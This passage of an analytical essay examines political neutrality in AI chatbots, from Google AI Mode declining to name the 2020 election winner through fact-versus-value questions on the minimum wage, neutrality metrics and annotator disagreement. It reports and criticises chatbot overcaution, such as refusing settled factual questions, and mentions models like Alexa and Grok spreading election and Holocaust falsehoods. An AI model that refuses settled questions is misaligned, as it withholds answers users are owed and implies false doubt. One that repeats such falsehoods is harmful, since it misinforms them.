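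Google's AI Mode, the chatbot inside its search engine, had a similar problem on 28 October. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reports that AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but told people who asked about 2020 to consult the Federal Election Commission. Google blamed a "technical gap", saying that its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. Answers about the 2022 Senate races had the same fault. By the next morning AI Mode was naming Biden as the 2020 winner.

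Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, points out that journalists who connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan had been getting a straight answer all along, and that Google didn't explain why. Molloy's best guess is that the checking system failed for 2020 and AI Mode was designed to decline whenever it couldn't check. Only Google can confirm this, but it fits the company's statement, including the fault with the Senate races, which would be an odd side effect of trying to please Trump.

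Whatever the cause, AI Mode gave a misleading impression. Molloy asked it whether Biden had won in 2020 and whether Trump had, and both times it said to look up the result. Each reply was harmless on its own, but naming the winners of 2016 and 2024 while refusing to name the winner of 2020 implies that there is some doubt about 2020. A chatbot that refused to discuss any election would be less useful, but it wouldn't imply this.

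### Why a topic filter makes this mistake

A developer can make a chatbot avoid politics in two main ways. The developer can first run each question through a classifier, a separate program that estimates how likely the question is to be political, and give the user a prepared refusal if the estimate is above some threshold. Or the developer can use the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, to tell it not to comment on politics. The model then has to classify questions as political or not, and the result may vary with their wording.

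Both methods sort questions by what they are about. But whether a question has a settled answer depends on the evidence, and on whether people's values affect the answer. These four questions show how little the two things have to do with each other:

| Question | Would a filter for politics stop it? | Does it have a settled answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 election? | Probably | Yes |
| Who should win the next election? | Probably | No, it depends partly on values |
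| When does my polling station close? | Quite possibly | Yes, but officials may change it |
| Is liquorice tasty? | No | No |

Changing the filter's threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the developer raises it until the chatbot says who won in 2020, the chatbot will probably also say who should win next time, because the two questions use nearly the same words. Lowering it again blocks both answers. A fact also becomes more likely to trigger the filter when a politician denies it. Obama's birthplace, for example, is more political than Abraham Lincoln's only because Trump spent years questioning it.

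A better filter would also check whether two people who agreed on all the evidence could still answer a flagged question differently because their values differ. They could disagree about who the best candidate was, so the developer's rules about contested values should apply to that question, but they couldn't disagree about who won in 2020, so the model should look up the result and give it. Current models can usually make this distinction when asked to. The filter fails because its designer had it check only the topic.

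### When declining is reasonable

Companies had reason to be careful. Alexa told some users that the 2020 election had been stolen, according to the Star Tribune's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. After the Washington Post contacted Amazon, Alexa began saying it couldn't answer those questions. That was an improvement, but it would have been better to say that Joe Biden won.

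Chatbots also made many mistakes about upcoming elections. Correctiv's *Don’t bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) reports a test of three chatbots on twelve political questions in German, English and Russian. Gemini wouldn't answer even the simplest, Copilot confused the leading candidates, and ChatGPT recommended Telegram channels that didn't exist. The Reuters Institute's *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-Checks* (2024) cites an investigation in which five models' answers about the American election were often inaccurate or misleading. ChatGPT could say who won in 2020, but in the days before the 2024 vote it failed to reject false rumours about fake ballots and faulty machines. According to Proof News' *What’s Up With ChatGPT?*, most of the other four products tested rejected them.

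A simple calculation shows when these risks justify a refusal. Count a right answer as worth 1, a refusal as 0, and a wrong answer as −c, where c measures how much harm the error does. If the chatbot has probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is

p − c(1 − p).

This is greater than 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Suppose that sending a voter to the wrong polling station, which could make her lose her vote, is nine times as bad as sending her to the right one is good. Then the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. A model that relies on old training data may well be less sure than that, because officials move polling stations and change deadlines.

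For the 2020 election, the same reasoning favors answering over refusing. Congress counted the electoral votes in January 2021, and the total won't change. If a chatbot is 99.9% sure that Biden won, refusing makes sense only if a wrong answer is at least 999 times as bad as a right answer is good. The calculation also makes refusal look better than it is by treating it as harmless. A chatbot that names the winners of other elections but refuses to do so for 2020 implies that the result is in doubt.

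Refusing also does more good if the chatbot sends people somewhere better. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* studied how Google's AI search tool and ChatGPT answered voters' questions in six states. CyberScoop reports that the two rounds of tests collected nearly a thousand responses, including answers to questions as basic as how to register to vote. Around 2 February 2026, Google's tool began returning lists of links instead of written summaries, especially for questions about elections. The lists came with no guidance and didn't consistently recommend official state sources. A voter who asks how to register needs a current official page, and a bare list of links leaves her to work out which one it is.

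A chatbot has good reason to decline to answer when election-night results are incomplete or when it can't check a local deadline. It should then say what it doesn't know and link to the officials who do. "I can't confirm tonight's result yet" describes the chatbot's evidence, like Sally's "Joe might be in Boston", whereas "I don't provide political commentary" wrongly implies that the result is a matter of opinion.

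### What false balance does to readers

Journalists faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. Many newspapers try to be fair by quoting both sides of a dispute, which works badly when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal had covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They took a sample of 636 articles, leaving out opinion pieces, and recorded how much attention each gave to the view that humans contribute to warming and to the view that natural variation explains it. Among the articles that dealt with this question:

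- 53% gave the two views roughly equal attention
- 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution
- 6% presented only the human contribution
- 6% emphasised doubts about it.

Climate scientists were much less divided than the coverage suggested, so the reporters had misrepresented the state of the science by following a norm meant to keep them fair. Maxwell Boykoff later found that American newspapers had largely stopped misrepresenting it this way by 2005 and 2006.

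The study measured only what newspapers printed. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested what readers concluded in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). His participants read about economic questions on which a panel of experts had either largely agreed or been divided. A control group saw only a complete count of how many experts took each side. A second group also saw comments from two experts who disagreed with each other.

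Participants who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, even though the count already showed how far the panel agreed. They also distinguished less clearly between questions with a strong consensus and questions without one. Even where the consensus was strong, they were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

Koehler's result raises a worry about AI models because it suggests that an accurate number doesn't cancel out a misleading layout. If 95 of 100 experts agree, one paragraph for each side gives the other 5 as much space as the 95. A model that opens with "Most experts think so" and then gives each side equal space may still leave its user thinking the question is open. It would do better to give the answer, explain the evidence, and briefly mention the minority view and why most experts reject it.

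The experiments bear more directly on Gemini's reply about Hitler than on its election refusals, because a refusal doesn't present either side. They also tested short written comments. Unlike Koehler's participants, a chatbot's user can ask which expert is right, though this helps only if the chatbot will answer.

A model still shouldn't hide the dispute about 2020. Trump's claim led hundreds of his supporters to riot at the Capitol, and people need to know about it to understand American politics since then. "Trump disputes the result" and "Biden won" are both true, but a model that gives only the first hasn't answered the question of who won.

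### The American government's rules for the AI it buys

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) prints in full. It requires agencies to buy only models developed in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
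- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's definition of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. But it also includes incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

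These concepts raise questions of several kinds. Psychologists can test whether people who sincerely reject prejudice still treat job applicants differently by race. Whether a lending rule leaves Black applicants with fewer loans is also a matter of fact, though calling the rule unjust takes a moral judgement. Some disputes about transgender people concern medical evidence, and others concern how to use the word "woman". The order classes all of this as ideology, so it treats some questions of fact as questions of value, as the topic filters also do.

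A defender could reply that the order forbids only manipulating responses, so a model may still describe research on unconscious bias when asked. That is a fair reading, supported by the principle of truth-seeking. But a company that wants to keep its contract has an incentive to be cautious about every concept on the list, and the easiest precaution is to have its model refuse to discuss them.

The case for the order is strongest where models got facts wrong. One example in the order is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Such a picture misinforms a user who wants to know what Vikings looked like, whatever anyone thinks about diversity today. Pichai had admitted that Gemini's responses showed bias. The order also applies only to what the government buys, on the grounds that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the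 private market, and it is reasonable for a government to expect accurate answers from a model it pays for.

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". New contracts must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Sellers must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. An agency can also ask for more, including:

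- the system prompt, particularly how it tells the model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation"
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results of any tests for bias, such as pairs of matching prompts on political topics.

Asking about filters is a good idea, because filters seem to have caused many of the refusals described above. The phrase "subject to individual interpretation" also comes close to the distinction a model needs to draw. But the guidance doesn't explain how to decide which questions are subject to interpretation, and Tom might say the 2020 election is one of them.

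Neither principle deals clearly with refusals. When America.gov declined to say who won the 2020 election, it didn't state anything untrue, so it may have complied with a rule about being truthful *in responding*. It also didn't openly favour any dogma. But the refusal helped one side of a partisan dispute, because only that side benefits if people think the result is uncertain. A rule against false neutrality, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, would have covered the case.

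Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes a different criticism in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Hickok calls the guidance a good starting point but objects that it lets companies evaluate their own models. Users' complaints generally go to the seller, which has an interest in playing them down. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had one when the guidance appeared. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month contract for Grok three months earlier, in September 2025.

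Grok is Hickok's main example of weak enforcement. Her organisation and others warned the budget office that Grok had promoted the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. That number is plainly a question of historical accuracy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found that agencies were expanding their use of Grok.

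She goes too far when she argues that language models have no way of determining whether something is true. A model that can search official records can check who won an election, and Google designed AI Mode to do that. But the independent tests she demands would help with refusals as well as falsehoods. An outside tester could ask a model who won each presidential election since 1789 and publish a list of the years for which it wouldn't answer.

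## "Should the minimum wage be raised?": questions that mix fact and value

Anna thinks the United States should raise its federal minimum wage, and Tom thinks it shouldn't. They may disagree about what a higher minimum would do, about whether those effects would be good on balance, or both. The question is mixed because the answer depends both on facts and on how people value the outcomes.

The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and hasn't changed since 2009. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute urged lawmakers to increase it in *The new Congress can’t tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage*, so people are likely to ask AI models often whether it should be raised.

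### What a $17 minimum would do

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the effects of bills for Congress. Its most recent full estimate is in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), which examined a bill to raise the minimum in yearly steps to $17 by July 2029. Without the bill, about 8.9 million workers would earn less than $17 that year. The CBO's average estimates were that:

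- 0.7 million more people would be without a job in 2029
- 0.4 million fewer people would be in poverty in 2029
- low-wage workers who kept their jobs would earn $238 billion more between 2024 and 2033
- workers would lose $86 billion over the same period because fewer of them had jobs.

A higher minimum wage would eliminate jobs for two main reasons. Employers would pass on some of the cost in higher prices, so customers would buy less, and some employers would replace low-paid workers with machines. But poorer families spend a larger share of any extra income, which supports jobs for a few years. Some employers also have enough bargaining power to hold wages below the competitive level, so a higher minimum can lead them to hire more people.

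The CBO can't be sure how these effects would balance out, so it ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about wage growth and how strongly employers would respond. It estimated a one-in-three chance of losing between 0.5 and 1.4 million jobs and a one-in-three chance of losing fewer than 0.5 million. The remaining third covers losses above 1.4 million and increases in employment.

Congress didn't pass the bill in time for those dates, so the figures would be different for a new bill. If wages rise anyway, fewer workers will earn less than $17, and a $17 minimum will have smaller effects, both good and bad. A model that quotes the estimate should include the bill and year it applies to.

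### The same figures, weighed differently

Politicians and commentators drew opposite conclusions from the CBO's report. Bobby Scott, a Democratic congressman, said in a statement from his office (2023) that the benefits for workers "far outweigh the potential costs". Greszler (2023) argued in *4 Ways Struggling Americans Would Bear Brutal Impact of $17 Minimum Wage* that the bill would make life harder for the households it was meant to help.

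They also emphasised different figures. Scott's headline was that up to 19 million workers would get a raise. That figure seems to combine the 8.9 million workers earning less than $17 with another 9.7 million earning just above it, but the CBO expected some of the first group to lose their jobs and only some of the second to get a raise. Greszler began with the job losses. So it is hard to tell how much their values differ and how much each has picked convenient numbers.

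It is easier to see the role of values if Anna and Tom accept all the CBO's figures. Suppose they both care only about low-wage workers' pay, but think that losing a dollar because you have no job is worse than gaining a dollar through a raise is good. A raise gives a lot of people somewhat more, while joblessness can take away somebody's whole income. Let r be how many times worse the lost dollar is. Then the value of the bill, in billions of dollars, is

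238 − 86r.

This is positive if r is less than about 2.8. If Anna sets r at 2, the result is $66 billion, so she supports the bill. If Tom sets r at 4, the result is -$106 billion, so he opposes it. Neither has made a mistake about the economy or the arithmetic.

The formula leaves out a lot, including customers who would pay higher prices and business owners who would earn less. Some people would also reject the idea that the question is about adding up gains and losses. Better forecasts wouldn't do much to change Tom's view if he thinks the government shouldn't forbid a job that both worker and employer want, or Anna's if she thinks nobody who works full time should be poor.

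### Different figures

Economists also disagree about the figures themselves. They often measure the effect on jobs with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. If a higher minimum wage raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10% and reduces their employment by 2%, the elasticity is −0.2. The lost jobs cancel roughly 20% of the gain in pay.

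In *Own-Wage Elasticity*, Dube and Zipperer (2024) collected estimates from 88 studies. The median own-wage elasticity of employment in the 72 studies published in academic journals was −0.13, so job losses would cancel only about 13% of the potential pay gains. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, Dube finds that the American states with the largest minimum wage increases had bigger pay gains for restaurant workers but no sign of worse effects on restaurant jobs.

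Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, dispute some of the best-known evidence for small effects on employment. They re-examined a 2019 study of 138 minimum-wage increases in American states, in which Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and others found that jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, but almost exactly as many appeared just above it.

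Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez first object that the study measured jobs as a share of the population. Suppose a state has a million people and 600,000 jobs before a minimum wage increase, and 980,000 people and 588,000 jobs after it. The share is 60% both times, although the state has lost 12,000 jobs. They find that population does tend to fall after increases. They also object that the study counted only jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. If a restaurant closes, that count can miss the job lost by its better-paid manager. When they counted jobs directly and included all wages, they found significant losses, especially in restaurants.

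These disagreements matter even to people who never change their values. The CBO's totals imply that lost jobs would cancel about 36% of the gains, since 86 is 36% of 238. For a more pessimistic figure, take one estimate for restaurants that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote, an elasticity of −0.52, although it is very imprecise. If we put each figure into the formula, Anna and Tom reach these conclusions:

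| Share of the pay gains that lost jobs cancel | The bill is worth it if r is below | Anna (r = 2) | Tom (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 7.7 | Raise it | Raise it |
| 36% | 2.8 | Raise it | Don't |
| 52% | 1.9 | Don't | Don't |

In the first and last rows, Anna and Tom agree about the law even though they weigh joblessness differently. That difference leads them to disagree only in the middle row. So learning more economics could end their disagreement, unlike the one about liquorice.

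How a particular minimum wage law affects employment is a question with one correct answer, whoever asks it. Nobody can observe the effect directly, because we would have to watch the same economy with and without the law. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* notes that many studies find little or no effect and many others find substantial job losses. That disagreement is a reason for an AI model to give a range, as the CBO did, rather than to call the number of jobs lost a matter of opinion.

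How much weight to give a lost job is a question of value. A moral realist may think it has a correct answer too, but Anna and Tom can't look it up. A model can treat this question like the ethics of eating meat and still correct either of them about the economics.

### Can we separate facts from values?

An obvious objection is that facts and values can't be separated this neatly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* calls them "deeply entangled" and cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued against a strict division between the two. People's values affect which sources and methods they find credible, and learning what a policy does can change their values.

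The CBO's report gives some support to this objection. It counts people below an official poverty line, which somebody had to decide was worth using. A family whose income rises from a dollar below the line to a dollar above it counts as having left poverty, while a family still just below it does not. The CBO also emphasised its average estimate of 0.7 million lost jobs over its median of 0.5 million, because the average gives more weight to the chance of very large losses. Either figure can be quoted honestly, but supporters of the bill would presumably prefer the median.

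My number r also mixes fact and value. A lost dollar may hurt more than a gained dollar helps, depending partly on how long people stay out of work and how joblessness affects their health, both of which researchers can study.

But the objection shows only that values influence what we choose to measure. Once we have chosen the official poverty line, the number of people below it in 2029 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the minimum wage. Putnam himself accepted that we can distinguish factual from evaluative claims for particular purposes. A model only needs to be able to identify which parts of an answer would change if the user's values changed. If Tom's values changed, r would change but the number of jobs lost would not.

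*Balanced Approval* also suggests that most disputes of fact are really about how to find and interpret evidence. The economists' dispute fits this description, since they disagree about whether to divide employment by population. But the choice of method can be right or wrong. If population falls after a minimum-wage increase, dividing by it can hide lost jobs, regardless of the researcher's politics.

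### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think a model can't be completely neutral about the minimum wage, partly because no point on the political spectrum is neutral. A moderate increase to $12 is as much a political position as $17 or $7.25. Declining to act also tends to favour whoever is already ahead. They describe four ways to approximate neutrality in single answers (refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency) and four more for whole systems or for all the AI models in use.

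In their notation, M(x) is system M's answer to question x, y* is a preferred answer, yᵢ is a particular viewpoint, and b(i) or B(i) describes its bias.

| Technique | Definition | Applied to the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The model gives no answer |
| Avoidance | The distance from M(x) to y* is greater than k | It says only what the minimum is now |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | It sets out all the reasonable views |
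| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | It argues for $17 and labels the answer as slanted |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L), for any user data K and L | Anna and Tom get much the same answer |
| Reflective neutrality | For a user with bias j, use Mⱼ | Anna gets a system that shares her leaning, and so does Tom |
| System transparency | Publish B(i) for system Mᵢ | The developer discloses which way the system leans |
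| Neutrality through diversity | The variance of M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) is greater than k | Different systems give a wide range of answers |

Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and each falls short on at least one. They don't compare accuracy, and none of the definitions requires it. A system that told everyone that a $17 minimum would eliminate no jobs would fully satisfy uniform neutrality. Reflective neutrality is worse, because it could give Anna and Tom different figures for the jobs lost under the same law. Giving them different answers might be defensible for r, but not for the number of jobs.

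They suggest using a decision tree to choose between the techniques for a single answer. The developer writes a fixed series of questions about the user's query, and the answers determine which technique the model uses. In their example, if the model can't give a balanced overview, it avoids the question instead of refusing, so that the user gets at least some information. The procedure is easy to inspect, but it is rigid and depends on the developer's judgement.

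They think the tree works for "Where can I vote?" but has trouble with "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people may interpret its questions differently. This is a bad sign, since the second question also has a well-supported answer. The tree would handle the climate question better if it included an early question about what the evidence shows, before any question about whether people disagree.

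Their other option is to let users choose the responses they prefer and train the model on those choices. That adapts better to unusual questions, but users may prefer answers that agree with them.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) tries to define neutrality by what people on each side think of an answer. Stray first rejects the simpler idea that a neutral model never changes anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but if good evidence was about to change a voter's mind, the model would have to hide the evidence, argue against it or lie.

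A change in people's opinions doesn't by itself show that a model is biased. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. Whether that was acceptable depends on whether the models persuaded people with good arguments or by leaving things out.

His alternative is maximum equal approval. A neutral answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same proportion of both. In *Balanced Approval*, Stray and his co-authors turn this into a formula. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be how much each side approves of answer y to question x. Let P(x) be the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that we can't improve on for one side without making the other side like them less. The neutral answer is the one in P(x) for which

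|s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

is smallest. Restricting the choice to the frontier matters because a refusal might annoy both sides equally. It would have a gap of zero, but an answer that both sides liked better would keep it off the frontier.

The definition follows from the paper's view that neutrality should keep the trust of both sides. If Anna and Tom each use a model that only their own side trusts, they will find it harder to agree on anything else. Critics of formal equality object that treating two sides alike can preserve an existing imbalance of power. The paper replies that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its size alone would.

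### What 7,434 people thought of the answers

To test the idea, they chose 20 divisive American policy issues, including the minimum wage, abortion and gun control. For each issue they used ten questions based on real Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers. Five were the default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote one answer for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

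In all, 7,434 Americans took part. Each stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), and found these averages across the 20 issues:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
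|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's answers show why the definition needs both parts. Their average gap was as small as the balanced answers', but both sides liked the balanced answers better. Grok also leaned towards liberals on some issues and conservatives on others, so some of its answers were lopsided even though its average was even. On average, liberals liked the other four models' default answers more than conservatives did.

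The most encouraging result is that each side rated the balanced answers only about 0.06 lower than answers that argued entirely for its own view. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, apparently because they objected to seeing the other side's case at all.

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which the paper describes as high approval. The score is a point on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", not a percentage of people, so 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT is the most neutral model, since only GPT had instructions to write a balanced answer.

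Participants' comments suggest that a good answer can teach people something. After reading Gemini's default answer on the minimum wage, one participant wrote, "It can hurt people as well." Others disliked balance itself. One said there were not two sides to the question of school vouchers. Participants criticised balanced answers for false balance more often than they criticised default answers for it.

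### Could both sides approve a false answer?

Suppose a model's answer is that a $17 minimum would lift 4 million people out of poverty and eliminate 7 million jobs. Both figures are ten times the CBO's. Anna's side may like the first figure and Tom's side the second, and few people on either side know the real numbers, so the answer could easily win more approval from both sides than a correct one.

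Both sides could also dislike a true answer. The CBO's estimate might disappoint supporters, because 0.4 million is small compared with the 8.9 million workers earning less than $17 an hour. It might also annoy opponents who expected the law to cause severe job losses.

The formula can rank a vague answer above a true one when only one side objects to the truth. Suppose Biden's voters give "Biden won in 2020" a score of 0.95 and Trump's voters give it 0.30, while both groups give "The result is disputed" a score of 0.50. If these are the only answers, both are on the frontier. The formula selects the second because it has no gap between the groups' scores, while the first has a gap of 0.65.

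Stray and his co-authors recognise the problem and restrict their study to issues that depend on values. They would ask whether a person favours a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. But somebody then has to sort the questions before applying the formula. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer about the minimum wage or a carbon tax will normally contain factual claims.

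They also reply that Anna's side and Tom's side each have a motive to object to the other's misleading arguments. If people rate such arguments lower, the answer that both sides approve of most equally should tend to be accurate. They cite research in which partisan motives helped ordinary people check facts.

This could work when a falsehood hurts one side and that side can recognise it. It wouldn't catch my inflated figures, which please both sides, or an error that neither side knows enough to notice. The study didn't test the reply and leaves it for future work. Researchers could test it by putting known errors into some balanced answers and seeing whether approval falls. If people approved of answers with the CBO's figures multiplied by ten as much as answers with the real ones, developers would need a separate check for accuracy.

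Deciding which sides to include is also difficult. The authors suggest choosing positions by whether enough people hold them, rather than by whether they are plausible. That is reasonable for views about how much a lost job matters, since the aim is to represent people's values. But for estimates of how many jobs would be lost, it would let a popular mistake count as a side.

### What other tests reward

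Other evaluations disagree about what a neutral model should do:

| Evaluation | What a model has to do to score well |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) | Help both sides equally well |
| OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) | Avoid political opinions of its own, one-sided coverage, inflaming or dismissing the user, and unjustified refusals |
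| *VAL-Bench* (2025) | Express the same underlying view however the question is framed |
| *Arbiters of Ambivalence* | Take neither of two opposing stances |

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for the best case for raising the minimum wage and then for the best case against it. Another model then judged whether the tested model had answered both prompts equally thoroughly and readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately scored refusals and whether each response acknowledged the other side's arguments.

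*VAL-Bench* also uses pairs of prompts that frame a controversy from opposite sides, about 115,000 of them drawn from Wikipedia, but it rewards nearly the opposite behaviour. A model that writes one excellent essay for a $17 minimum and another against it should do well on Anthropic's test, but it risks a low score on *VAL-Bench* because the two essays seem to express different values. Anthropic's standard makes more sense when a user like Tom asks for an essay, since he doesn't assume that the model believes what he asks it to argue. Consistency matters more when he asks what the model itself thinks, or how many jobs the law would eliminate.

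OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some with a liberal or conservative charge. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced their objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI counts an answer as biased if it emphasises one perspective where several are legitimate, so a grader has to decide whether a view is legitimate before deciding whether the model should have included it.

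*Balanced Approval* criticises the companies' tests for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, for not asking people on each side what they think, and for defining terms such as "balance" loosely. It also calls the tests proprietary, which is partly unfair to Anthropic, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading method. Both companies used models as judges, but *Arbiters of Ambivalence* showed that models that write neutral answers often take sides when judging. Anthropic had other models, including one of OpenAI's, repeat some of the grading and got broadly similar results, but models from different companies could share a bias.

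None of these four tests systematically separates questions of fact from questions of value. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* chose tasks on which people lack a consensus, but people can also disagree about facts. Anthropic's test could give full marks to two equally polished essays that both contained made-up statistics. Applied to the 2020 election, it might also penalise a model for being more willing to argue that Biden won than that Trump did.

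*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) is more promising because it sets a different standard for each type of prompt. Questions about the minimum wage show why one standard isn't enough. If Anna asks what the CBO expects, the answer should be accurate, even if it pleases only one side. If she asks for a speech in favour of $17 and Tom asks for one against it, the model should write both well, without making up figures. If she asks whether Congress should raise the minimum, the model should give the best estimates and explain which values would lead someone to each conclusion.

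The model can often do more than list both sides. If Tom says that a dollar lost through joblessness matters four times as much as a dollar gained through a raise, the model can tell him that the CBO's figures then count against the bill and Dube and Zipperer's median estimate counts in favour of it. He would then know that his answer depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and could ask the model about the evidence for each.

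## "Is this comment offensive?": disagreement in the labels used to train models

The neutrality tests in the last section apply to finished models, but disagreement also matters earlier, when developers train a model on people's judgements. To build a filter for offensive comments, for example, a developer pays annotators to mark thousands of comments as offensive or not. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the annotators' labels, and the model can then label comments that no annotator has seen.

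Chatbots learn from people in a similar way. Annotators compare two answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones they picked. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites research on two such datasets where annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples. Yet the major public datasets either use one annotator per example or merge several people's choices into a single label.

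### Ten annotators and one comment

Suppose ten annotators read a joke about a religious minority. Four of them belong to that minority. Three of the four, including Anna, call the joke offensive. The fourth, Tom, doesn't mind it, and neither do the six annotators from outside the group. The developer could record this in several ways:

- Majority label: the comment is not offensive, which counts as 0.
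- Soft label: 0.3, the share of annotators who called it offensive.
- Labels by group: 0.75 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else.

What the model learns depends on how training measures its errors. A common measure is cross-entropy. If the label is q and the model gives the comment a probability p of being offensive, the error is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p equals q. So after training on many comments like this one, a model learns to answer 0 from majority labels and 0.3 from soft labels. From group labels it learns two answers, one for each group. The developer could also train on each of the ten labels in turn, which has the same effect as using the soft label because the average error is the same.

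Suppose a website hides comments that score above 0.5. The joke stays up whether the developer used the majority label or the soft one, so the soft label makes a difference only if the site lowers its threshold or shows the score to a moderator. With group labels, the site can adjust the estimate for its own readers. If half of its readers belong to the minority, about 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 37.5% of them would probably object. The 30% figure depended partly on who the annotators happened to be.

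None of these labels shows why people disagreed. Anna and Tom may simply feel differently about jokes like this. But if the comment contains a word that Anna knows is a slur and most of the others have never seen, the majority has missed a fact. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotators' disagreements, mentions a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. A majority vote would favour whichever group had more people.

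### Perspectivism in machine learning

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise to remove. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objected that this approach assumes each item has a single correct label, or ground truth, and ignores items for which several answers are plausible. In machine learning, keeping annotators' differing labels is called perspectivism.

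Basile, Cabitza and colleagues argue for a perspectivist approach to labelling in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a later version in 2023. In the weak form of this approach, researchers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, while in the strong form they keep all the labels for training and testing. One of their reasons is practical, since a model that has learned where experts disagree can flag borderline cases for a doctor. Another is fairness, because a majority label makes the majority's opinion look like a fact. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake.

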